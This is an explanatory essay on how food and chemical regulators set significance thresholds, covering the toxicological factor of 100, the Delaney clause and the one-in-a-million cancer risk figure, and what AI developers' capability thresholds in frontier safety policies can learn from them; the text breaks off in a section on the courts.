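# How regulators decide that a risk is significant, and what AI capability thresholds can learn from them

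## What a significance threshold is and why AI developers need one

A significance threshold is the level at which a law or policy treats a risk as large enough to justify action. Laws on food, workplaces and pollution depend on such thresholds but seldom state them. Legislators tell an agency to act on "significant" or "unreasonable" risks, or to keep exposures "safe", and leave the agency to work out how large a risk that is. *Significant Risk Is Not the Antonym of De Minimis Risk* (Byrd and Lave, 1987) lists six federal statutes and 25 sets of regulations in the United States that use the phrase "significant risk", on subjects as varied as uranium waste, medical devices and ship traffic.

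Companies that build the most capable AI models now face the same task. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that calls for stronger safeguards once a model could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Because no instrument can measure whether help is significant, somebody has to review a model's test results and make a significance finding, an official decision that a risk is large enough to justify action under the law or policy.

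Setting a threshold is difficult partly because it means drawing a line across something continuous. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, notes from a workshop held with the UK's AI Security Institute, opens with the questions of how many hot days make a heatwave and how many people make a crowd. A convention is usually enough to define a crowd, but a line for cancer deaths or weapons attacks also settles who bears a harm and who pays to prevent it, so both groups want reasons for where it is drawn.

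### An estimate and a choice

Every threshold for risk rests on an estimate of how large the risk is and a choice of how much risk to accept. Suppose toxicologists estimate that a solvent will cause 30 extra cancer deaths for every million workers who spend their careers breathing it. Regulators call this kind of figure a lifetime risk, meaning the added probability that one person suffers the harm from exposure over a lifetime or a working life. An agency that tolerates 10 extra deaths per million will restrict the solvent, while one that tolerates 100 will not. More animal studies would not settle this disagreement, because both agencies accept the estimate and differ over how much risk a worker should have to bear. Agencies with the same limit of 100 can also disagree if one accepts the estimate of 30 and the other thinks the true figure is nearer 300.

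Professional risk managers separate estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The organisation estimates the risk during analysis, then evaluates it against a standard of acceptable risk that it should have set during planning. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for this order because a company that sees the estimate first has strong incentives to decide that the result is acceptable. They concede that a company that fixes its limit first has an incentive to produce a low estimate instead.

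Koessler and colleagues cite US civil aviation guidance under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can estimate from test data and component records whether a design meets that limit, but this evidence cannot show that the limit should be one in a billion rather than one in a hundred million. To set the limit, a regulator has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety measures should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Participants at the OECD workshop warned that a precise-looking probability can hide how much the choice depends on value judgements.

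### Hazard, risk and the grey zone

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on the condition of its valves and how many people live downwind.

The same distinction separates two kinds of threshold in AI policy. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm, such as one extra death per million people exposed. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or further review. Ability is closer to a hazard than to a risk. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen does damage only if someone who intends harm gets access to it, finds the equipment and gets past any defences. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which developers use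 because it is much easier to test for. They propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. They thought this could make thresholds too strict. It could presumably also make them too lax if attackers are more numerous or better equipped than the developer assumed.

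A de minimis risk is one that regulators treat as too small for the law to address. Byrd and Lave argue that a risk above that level is not necessarily significant. In British nuclear regulation, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Where a law has no rule for the middle, the outcome depends heavily on the burden of proof, which determines who must show that a risk is or is not significant and who loses if the evidence is unclear. In 1980, the US Supreme Court ruled against a workplace limit on benzene because the agency had not first found that the risk was significant.

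Statistical significance is different from the significance of a risk. Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, whether or not the difference matters. In a trial with a million people in each group, a drug that raised the share of people with mild headaches from 10 to 10.2 percent would easily pass the statistical test, but few regulators would care. It is more dangerous to dismiss a risk because a result is not statistically significant. If five out of ten novices completed a hazardous laboratory task with an AI model and two out of ten completed it without one, the result would fail the test, because chance would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time even if the model were useless. But the result would still be quite compatible with a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success.

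### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

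The policies began as voluntary promises, and some of their contents now have a basis in law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces parts of the regulation in California, New York and the European Union to these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit these requirements. The California law and the EU code both leave companies to draft their own capability thresholds, whereas food and workplace statutes typically give the equivalent job to a public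 agency.

Most policies share what the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of large developers, calls an "if-then" structure: if a model can do a certain thing, then certain protections must follow. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the whole chain:

1. Staff map the ways in which a model could lead to severe harm and define the smallest set of abilities each would require. That set becomes the capability threshold, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level.
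2. Evaluators test the model for those abilities. They work with an earlier alert threshold too, so that a model does not pass the real one unnoticed between two rounds of testing.
3. If the model gets there, engineers add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make it up, from theft. Others limit misuse, for example by monitoring users or training the model to refuse.
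4. Staff assess the risk that remains and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level.
5. An internal governance body accepts or rejects that conclusion before the company releases the model.

The company has to judge significance twice in this chain, first when it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and again when it decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The wording is loose at both points. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the corresponding threshold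 at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, and then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind also has a lower tier of threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe", so its policy uses "significant" for the lesser of two grades, although the same word triggers a legal duty in many US statutes.

These thresholds all concern counterfactual uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Developers must therefore choose which tools to use as the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Microsoft uses currently available tools, including AI models that anyone can download. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline gives a steady standard but may hold back a careful developer while others release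 similar models with weaker protections, whereas a moving baseline avoids that problem but allows "risk creep". For example, if each of ten successive models raised the yearly chance of an attack by 10% over the previous model, no single release would look alarming, but the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start.

Developers acknowledge that their thresholds are loose. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it admits that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. These are fair points, and legislators who write "significant" into a statute could make similar ones. A number chosen too early can be worse than a vague word if it ties everyone to a test that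 soon becomes outdated as models improve.

OpenAI has gone further than other developers in quantifying what counts as severe harm. Under its policy, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk threshold also needs a probability, which this definition doesn't give. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at only 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

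The wording of thresholds has begun to matter in practice. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* the first model to meet its highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical". The company was already rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Three tests for a threshold

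Regulators have worked on how to decide which risks are significant for some seventy years, and AI developers for about three. People disagree about how much the developers can learn from the regulators. At the OECD workshop, which included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, some participants doubted that AI could have comparable thresholds, because AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have little history of accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators started to discuss thresholds. Three tests make it possible to compare thresholds across such different fields without assuming that either side is right.

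A threshold is grounded if it follows from evidence and a stated value judgement. Someone else who had the same data and accepted the same judgement could then arrive at roughly the same level.

A threshold is contestable if outsiders, such as workers, rival firms or citizens' groups, can challenge it before a court or regulator that can overrule the body that set it, and sometimes win. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that developers cannot decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to define the limit.

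A threshold is revisable if it can change in response to new evidence, through a procedure that everyone knew beforehand and with published reasons. An approaching product launch should not be a reason to change it.

Whether a threshold is well justified is a separate question from whether outsiders can challenge it. An agency may pick a round number with almost no justification and still give objectors a fair hearing. A company may derive its limit carefully in a document that no one outside the company has the power to overturn.

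## Toxicology: dividing the harmless animal dose by 100

Since the 1950s, toxicologists have set safe doses for many chemicals in food by feeding each chemical to animals at several doses, finding the highest dose that does no visible harm, and dividing it by 100. The result is the amount that a person can supposedly eat safely every day for life. Agencies around the world still use this method for food additives and pesticide residues, although they rejected it for substances that cause cancer, which may have no harmless dose.

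Toxicologists start with the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study found no harmful effect. They divide this dose by 100, a safety factor that allows for differences between animals and people and among people. Many agencies now prefer the name "uncertainty factor".

### How the FDA arrived at 100

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, pharmacologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (Dourson and Stara, 1983) summarises their reasons. People may be more sensitive than laboratory animals, and some people are more sensitive than others. Some people are also ill, whereas the animals are healthy. The many additives and contaminants in a normal diet might also strengthen each other's effects.

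In a group interview for FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980), Fitzhugh and three retired colleagues recalled where the number came from. Fitzhugh said they had gone back over materials already used in food and drugs and compared what was safe in animals with what was toxic in people. Bert Vos remembered that 100 had seemed so large that nobody could be wrong by more than that. Geoffrey Woodard suggested they "got the figure first" and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of it. Woodard also mentioned a colleague's list of 300 chemicals, on which animals and people differed about tenfold on average. That tenfold difference, multiplied by a round 10 for safety, gave 100.

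These are memories from a quarter of a century later, and Fitzhugh admitted that his memory was dull. But nobody at the interview described a calculation that would have ruled out 80 or 200. When the interviewer asked whether they had debated 80 or 500 instead of 100, Fitzhugh guessed that the figure had "just developed over the years". Companies at the time objected that a factor of 100 was unreasonably large.

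The number soon spread beyond the United States. In June 1957, the joint food additives committee of two UN agencies met in Geneva and accepted 100 as an adequate margin "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary" (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013, *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*). The committee repeated most of the FDA's reasons. It added that the exposed population is far larger than any group of test animals, and that it is hard to estimate how much of an additive people eat.

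The explanation of 100 as ten times ten came later, during the 1970s and early 1980s, when toxicologists began to assign a factor of 10 to differences between animals and people and another 10 to differences among people. The total stayed at 100, although this explanation left out the combined effects of several chemicals, which had been one of the original reasons for the number. In 1981 a UN panel on pesticides considered such interactions and decided against changing its methods, because the possible combinations were unlimited and there were very few data.

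The toxicologist Andrew Renwick then split each factor of 10 into two smaller factors. The first allows for how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a substance, and the second for how strongly the tissues react to it. The International Programme on Chemical Safety adopted a version in 1994 that uses 4 and 2.5 for the step from animals to people, and about 3.2 each for differences among people. According to Martin and colleagues, Renwick admitted that the limited data would support a full 10 for the first factor alone. He chose values that multiplied to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

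### From a rat study to a daily intake

Suppose rats eat feed containing 200 mg of an additive per kilogram for two years without visible harm, while rats on the next higher dose develop liver damage. Toxicologists first convert the feed concentration into a dose. If nobody has recorded how much the rats ate, the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends multiplying the concentration by 0.05 for rats in long studies. That gives a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day.

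Dividing by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake (ADI) of 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. The World Health Organization (WHO) assumes an adult weighs 60 kg, so an adult could eat 6 mg a day. EFSA assumes 70 kg for Europeans, which raises the limit to 7 mg. A 12 kg toddler could eat 1.2 mg.

WHO defines the ADI as the daily dose that appears to be "without appreciable risk" over a lifetime, on the facts known at the time. It has never specified how large a risk must be to count as appreciable. Lehman and Fitzhugh's method therefore produces a precise number of milligrams from a standard as vague as the word "significant" in a statute.

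Toxicologists divide by a larger number when they have less evidence. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the FDA recommended dividing by 1,000 if it had only shorter studies in two species, and by 2,000 if it had them in only one. With the same animal dose of 10 mg, the adult's allowance would fall from 6 mg a day to 0.6 or 0.3 mg.

Good data on a substance can also replace part of the factor. If measurements showed that people clear the additive from their bodies just as rats do, the 4 in Renwick's scheme would become 1, the overall factor would fall to 25, and the allowance would rise to 24 mg a day. EFSA has used data in this way for phosphates and sulphites, among other additives.

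### What a small study can miss

Whether a study finds an effect depends partly on how many animals the researchers use. If a dose harms a fraction *p* of animals, the chance that none of *n* animals shows any harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean result is hard to reconcile with a rate so high that this chance falls below 5 percent. The highest rate that remains compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore

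*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Animals tested, none harmed | Highest compatible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Unless the group is very small, dividing 3 by the number of animals gives nearly the same answer. The exact formula works for any test in which the event never occurs. If ten people try a hazardous task with an AI model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

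Toxicologists don't usually require zero cases, since some animals fall ill without any chemical. They compare each dosed group with an undosed control group and look for a statistically significant difference, which a smaller study is less likely to find. Suppose an additive damages the liver in 20 percent of rats at 30 mg per kilogram, in 2 percent at 10 mg, and never in undosed rats. A laboratory with 50 rats per group would expect about ten damaged livers at 30 mg and one at 10 mg. Ten against none is a clear difference, but one against none could easily be chance, so the NOAEL would be 10 mg. A laboratory with ten rats per group would expect only two damaged livers at 30 mg, which could also easily be chance. Its NOAEL would be 30 mg, and the ADI would be three times as high because the study used fewer rats.

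EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) confirms that studies with small groups or insensitive methods tend to produce higher NOAELs. For studies that count how many animals show an effect, it estimates that an average of about 10 percent of animals are affected at the NOAEL. Martin and colleagues cite cases as high as 25 percent. The NOAEL is therefore often a dose that causes effects the study was too small to detect.

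A company that wants a generous limit has little reason to pay for more animals. International test guidelines recommend how to design a study, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The choice of doses also matters, because the NOAEL has to be one of the doses tested. If harm starts at 60 mg and the laboratory tested only 10 mg and 100 mg, the NOAEL is 10 mg.

### The benchmark dose

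The benchmark dose method repairs much of this by using the results from all the dose groups together. In EFSA's version, a toxicologist takes the following steps:

1. Choose a small but biologically relevant change from the level in undosed animals, such as liver damage in an extra 10 percent of them. This is the benchmark response.
2. Fit curves to the results at every dose. Several shapes usually fit about equally well, so EFSA averages over a standard set of them.
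3. Find the dose at which the averaged curve reaches the benchmark response. This is the benchmark dose.
4. Calculate the range of doses that could plausibly produce that response, given the scatter in the data, and take the lower limit. The true benchmark dose should lie above this limit with 95 percent probability.
5. Divide the lower limit by the usual safety factor.

Basing the ADI on the lower limit reverses the incentive. If a large and a small study both put the benchmark dose at 20 mg per kilogram, the large study might have a lower limit of 15 mg and the small one, whose results are more uncertain, a lower limit of 8 mg. The ADI would then be 0.15 mg per kilogram from the large study and 0.08 mg from the small one, so a company that wanted a higher ADI would need better evidence.

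The method still depends on judgement. Someone has to decide which kind of harm matters and how much of it to use as the benchmark, and liver damage in an extra 10 percent of animals is not a safe outcome. Toxicologists choose a response of about this size because an ordinary animal study can measure it. Martin and colleagues point out that below this level, curves that fit the data equally well can give very different answers, so the method relies on the safety factor to get from the benchmark dose to a safe one. More and colleagues apply the same factor of 100 to a benchmark dose as to a NOAEL, so the benchmark dose improves the number that toxicologists divide but gives them no new reason to divide it by 100.

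Agencies have adopted the benchmark dose unevenly. EFSA has preferred it since 2009, and its current guidance binds its own panels and strongly recommends the method to companies that submit applications. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) maintains its own software for the calculation, and an expert group convened by WHO has agreed on common concepts. But in 2017, EFSA's pesticide reviews still used the benchmark dose only in specific cases, according to *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 49th Session*, a paper for international talks on pesticide residues. More and colleagues want changes to the test guidelines, which were designed with the NOAEL in mind, but do not ask for a general review of older limits based on NOAELs, particularly where people's exposure is well below those limits.

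### Whether 100 is enough

The risk that remains after dividing a dose by 100 depends on how steeply risk falls with dose. If risk fell in strict proportion to dose, an undetected effect in 10 percent of people at the NOAEL would become an effect in one person in 1,000 at the ADI. If the body coped completely with small doses, the risk would be zero. Dourson and Stara looked at how steeply deaths fell with dose in 490 tests of lethal doses in rats. For an average chemical, dividing the dose by 2.4 reduced deaths from half of the animals to about one in 700. A tenfold reduction was enough to do this for about 92 percent of the chemicals. These figures support a factor of 10 for differences among individuals, but only indirectly, because laboratory rats are much more alike than people and death is a cruder measure than the effects toxicologists use to set an ADI.

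Comparisons between animals and people show that a factor of 10 is about right for rats, with little margin. People were on average about 12 times as sensitive as rats to a set of poisonous metals, with a range from 2.5 to 152. For single doses of pesticides the average was about 11, but for repeated doses it was only about 3. Much of the difference comes from body size, because small animals process most substances faster for their weight. Adjusting for size alone takes a factor of about 7 for a mouse, 4 for a rat and 1.4 for a dog, so a factor of 10 leaves much more margin after a dog study than after a mouse study.

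For 61 cancer drugs, researchers compared the dose that killed a tenth of the animals with the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The two doses differed by more than a factor of ten for 37 percent of the drugs in mice, 19 percent in rats and 3 percent in dogs. Cancer drugs are a poor sample of all chemicals, though, and the patients were already seriously ill.

The factor of 10 for differences among people covers most healthy adults. Renwick and a colleague estimated that it would not cover 162 adults per million. Other researchers used a larger database to estimate how many people would still react at a tenth of the dose that affects 5 percent of people. Their estimate was at most 8 in 100,000 for half of the chemicals, and at most 2 in 1,000 for 95 percent of them.

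The factor of 100 is particularly likely to be too small for newborn babies. Renwick's scheme allows for people who take up to 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear a drug. In a study of 44 drugs, about a quarter of full-term babies in their first week took longer than that, as did 70 percent of premature babies. No child aged two months or older exceeded the allowance. EFSA does not apply ADIs to babies under 16 weeks and has separate guidance for them.

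Several researchers have combined both kinds of difference to estimate how often 100 is too small. Martin and colleagues found that these estimates ranged from less than 5 to nearly 40 percent of chemicals for rodent studies, depending largely on the statistical distributions each researcher assumed. Using the one analysis that met their standards, they calculated 15 to 20 percent for studies in rats. These estimates leave out unusually sensitive groups, such as people whose genes make them slow to break down certain substances. The factor of 100 is therefore not a worst-case assumption, though it is commonly described as one. This doesn't mean that one in six permitted chemicals is hurting people, because many people may eat far less than the ADI.

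Whether 100 is large enough also depends on how many people a regulator is prepared to leave unprotected. One group of researchers proposed that, with 95 percent confidence, an acceptable dose should cause a minimal adverse effect in fewer than one person in 100,000. The factor often falls short of that standard, even for healthy adults. It would look much better against a standard of one in 1,000, but no law sets either figure.

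### Arbitrary, but useful

Martin and colleagues call the original choice of 100 arbitrary, and the FDA pharmacologists' own recollections mostly support this. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* (2021) calls it a misconception that uncertainty factors in general are arbitrary, and quotes an old maxim that an educated mind is content with as much precision as the subject allows. The maxim is a fair reason to accept a round number, but it doesn't explain why that number should be 100 rather than 50 or 300, which would fit the later data about as well. The data do rule out a factor of around 10, which in many cases would not cover even the difference between a mouse and a person.

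A better defence of the factor is that it is practical. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* (2023) notes that it is easy to apply without further research on each chemical, though it may be too strict for some substances and too lax for others. An agency that had to work out a separate factor for every additive would either take years over each one or have to guess. A known default also makes it harder for a company to bargain for a special factor when its product is reviewed. The drawback is that errors are hard to see, because the agency does the same division for every chemical, whether the resulting limit is far too strict or too weak.

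The acceptable daily intake (ADI) is therefore only partly justified as a threshold. Evidence supports the rough size of the factor of 100, but nobody has stated the value judgement needed to tell whether it is large enough. The basis for revising the factor is clearer, at least for a single chemical, because published rules explain how data on that chemical can replace part of the default.

The default itself is much harder to change. EFSA kept the factor of 100 when it revised its guidance in October 2026, after a public consultation that spring. Bennekou and colleagues thought that the factor's scientific basis needed a fresh evaluation, but so many countries use the number that any change would need international agreement. They therefore asked EFSA to convene an international expert group instead of attempting the evaluation alone.

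## The food additive cancer ban and the one-in-a-million figure

Dividing an animal dose by 100 makes sense only if a small enough dose does no harm. In the 1950s many cancer researchers doubted that carcinogens had a harmless dose, and in 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer, whatever the dose. The FDA later settled on a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as small enough to disregard. Courts would not let the agency apply that number to the ban itself, which still covers additives and food colours.

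### The Delaney clause and its exception

The ban is named after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led an inquiry into chemicals in food. The 1958 law required companies to show that an additive was safe, and under the Delaney clause no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress added a similar clause for colours in 1960. According to Cooper (1985), a former FDA chief counsel, in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, the FDA has never taken "safe" to mean free of all risk, so the clause treated cancer more strictly than other risks. FDA scientists still decide whether a study shows that an additive causes cancer, but if they find that it does, the clause bans the additive however small the risk.

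Congress chose a limit of zero largely because nobody could defend any other limit. Rodricks cites testimony by the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), a memoir of his years as an FDA scientist. Flemming relayed the National Cancer Institute's view that nobody could tell how much of a carcinogen it took to give a person cancer.

Farmers at the time were giving cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that made them grow faster but had caused cancer in animals. In 1962 Congress made an exception for such drugs. A farmer could give a carcinogenic drug to an animal as long as inspectors using an FDA-approved test found "no residue" in its meat, milk or eggs.

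### What "no residue" meant

No chemical test can show that a substance is absent, only that there is less of it than the test can detect. In 1958 the smallest detectable amount was 50 parts per million, according to the law professor Merrill, and by 1979 chemists could detect parts per trillion. Meat with one part per million of a drug would have passed the older test, but that is a million times the amount chemists could detect two decades later. Better detection had made the legal limit far stricter, although nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

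Rodricks faced the same problem with aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen produced by mould on peanuts. Aflatoxin is a contaminant, so the Delaney clause did not apply, but the FDA had still based its limit on what chemists could detect. The agency lowered the limit from 30 to 20 micrograms per kilogram in the early 1970s. By 1972 chemists could detect 2 micrograms per kilogram, and a limit at that level would have condemned a large part of the peanut crop. Rodricks also saw that a potent carcinogen could stay in food at higher levels than a weak one because it was harder to detect.

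The question became urgent in the early 1970s, after doctors linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The FDA had to decide how sensitive a test for residues should be. If it demanded proof that no molecule remained, no drug could qualify for the exception Congress had written.

### From one in 100 million to one in a million

The FDA found an answer in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), by Mantel and Bryan of the National Cancer Institute. They argued that regulators should choose a very small risk and work out which dose would produce it. Experiments alone could not identify that dose, because showing with 99 percent confidence that a dose carried a risk below one in 100 million would take about 460 million mice without a single tumour. Insisting on absolute safety could even weaken protection, because regulators would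 in practice accept a tumour-free result in 100 mice, which is compatible with a tumour rate as high as 4.5 percent.

If 10 out of 100 mice develop tumours, the true rate could be as high as 19.2 percent. Mantel and Bryan start from this upper limit and assume that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation further down the tail of a bell curve. Reducing the risk from 19.2 percent to one in 100 million takes about 4.7 tenfold cuts, so the "virtually safe" dose is 1/55,000 of the dose tested. With no tumours in 100 mice, it would be 1/8,300, and with none in 1,000 mice, 1/1,000. A company that wanted a higher limit would therefore have to test more animals, whereas small studies tend to produce higher limits when the limit is based on the no-observed-effect dose.

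Mantel and Bryan assumed that the response fell by one standard deviation for each tenfold cut in dose. They argued that this slope was likely to err on the side of safety, because in most experiments the response fell faster, by about three standard deviations for antibiotics and ten or more for many poisons. They offered one in 100 million only as an example of a risk that one might regard as virtually zero, and wrote that other arbitrary definitions would do as well.

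In July 1973 the FDA proposed to use their method to define "no residue". A drug company would have to supply a test that could detect any residue whose calculated risk was above the chosen level. In its Federal Register notice (1973), the agency gave one in 100 million as an example and called the resulting exposure "arbitrary but conservative". The agency gave much more thought to how people would encounter the drug. For instance, if a drug treated a disease that affected at most a tenth of animals, the company could assume a tenth of the exposure and use one in 10 million in the calculation.

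The final rule of February 1977 raised the permitted risk from Mantel and Bryan's one in 100 million to one in a million. Rodricks credits the new figure to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's top lawyer until 1975, who proposed it after long discussions with Rodricks and other scientists. Hutt used to say that the FDA did not permit doses that were only "virtually" safe, so the term "virtually safe dose" became "safe dose".

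The FDA gave its reasons in notices from 1977 and 1979, excerpted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*. Many commenters had objected that one in 100 million was needlessly strict, and the commissioner agreed that it ruled out useful products with little gain for public health. The agency wanted to allow the highest level of risk that would "not significantly increase the human cancer risk", so that companies could use the exception Congress had given them. Outsiders had suggested figures from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA admitted that choosing between one in a million and one in 10,000 was difficult, and said it had taken the more cautious figure.

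If a drug had given all 220 million Americans of the time a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, it would have caused about 220 cancers over their lifetimes, or three a year. A risk of one in 10,000 would have caused about 300 a year, and a risk of one in 100 million would have caused two in total. These figures show why an agency would reject a limit of one in 10,000 and not insist on one in 100 million, but the same reasoning would support one in 500,000 or one in three million. The FDA's own criterion gave no basis for choosing among them, because it used the word "significantly" to define which risks were insignificant.

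The number then spread beyond cattle drugs. The EPA later used it for air pollution, and *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) found that many authorities and countries had made it a common standard for cleaning up hazardous waste. When Kelly telephoned federal officials who worked with the figure, none could document where it came from. The FDA had published its reasons, but they concerned drug residues in meat, and other agencies had adopted the number without them.

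The FDA withdrew the 1977 rule after a trade association went to court, then published new proposals in 1979 and 1985. The rule in force today, *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals*, dates from December 31, 1987. As the FDA explained in 2002, "no residue" now means a residue with a maximum lifetime risk of about one in a million.

### Drawing a line down to zero

The 1977 rule still relied on Mantel and Bryan's curve, although Rodricks remembers the model as linear. By then, statisticians had shown that the curve could underestimate risk at very low doses. The FDA later switched to the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose.

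If 10 mg of a substance per kilogram of body weight per day causes tumours in an extra 10 percent of animals, the model implies a risk of 1 percent for each milligram. One in a million is a ten-thousandth of 1 percent, so it corresponds to a daily dose of 0.0001 mg per kilogram, or 1/100,000 of the dose tested.

Other curves can pass through the same result at 10 mg and give very different answers at low doses:

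| Assumed curve | Extra tumours at 5 mg/kg | Dose with a risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line to zero | 5.0% | 0.0001 mg/kg |
| Mantel and Bryan's slope | 5.7% | 0.003 mg/kg |
| Risk proportional to the square of the dose | 2.5% | 0.03 mg/kg |
| No risk below 1 mg/kg, straight line above | 4.4% | 1 mg/kg |

The permitted dose varies by a factor of 10,000 depending on the curve. An ordinary experiment could not show which curve is right, because they all predict between one and three extra tumours in a group of 50 animals at 5 mg. The curve also determines how much the permitted dose changes with the chosen level of risk. Moving from one in 100 million to one in a million raises the dose a hundredfold on a straight line, but only about sevenfold on Mantel and Bryan's curve.

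A straight line is biologically plausible because cancer can start from a mutation in a single cell, and one molecule might be enough to cause that mutation. The line is also plausible if a chemical speeds up a process that already gives some people cancer, since a little more of the same cause should then produce a few more cases. Regulators also had a practical reason to use the line, which is that most plausible curves run below it at low doses, so it gives an upper limit on the risk. The true risk at 0.0001 mg may be far below one in a million, or zero.

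Critics have attacked the model for its origins in radiation research. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces it to a National Academy of Sciences genetics panel whose members believed, on weak evidence, that radiation damage to genes was irreparable and cumulative. The memoir *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment* adds that the early experiments used fruit fly sperm, which cannot repair DNA as other cells do. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk from every carcinogen rises in a straight line with dose. But a regulator who abandons the model needs to know where the threshold lies for a particular chemical, and these criticisms do not show that.

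The outcome therefore depended largely on who had the burden of proof. In the late 1970s a group of scientists from several federal agencies, chaired by Rodricks, concluded that any dose of a carcinogen might cause cancer. Several members, including Rodricks, thought that some carcinogens, such as the sweetener saccharin, probably did have thresholds, but they wanted whoever proposed a threshold to supply the evidence for it. Experts for the drug industry tried to do so for DES. Elwood Jensen, who studied hormones and cancer, testified that DES acted just like the natural oestrogen already present in meat and in people, so a trace more would make no difference. But if natural oestrogen causes some cancers, a little more may cause a few more. The FDA found the evidence for a threshold inadequate, calculated that detectable residues carried more than the permitted risk, and banned DES in livestock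 in 1979.

### The courts refuse a de minimis exception

At first, the FDA used one in a million only to interpret "no residue", a phrase in an exception that Congress itself had written. The Delaney clause for ordinary additives contained no such phrase, but Cooper describes how the agency extended the idea step by step.

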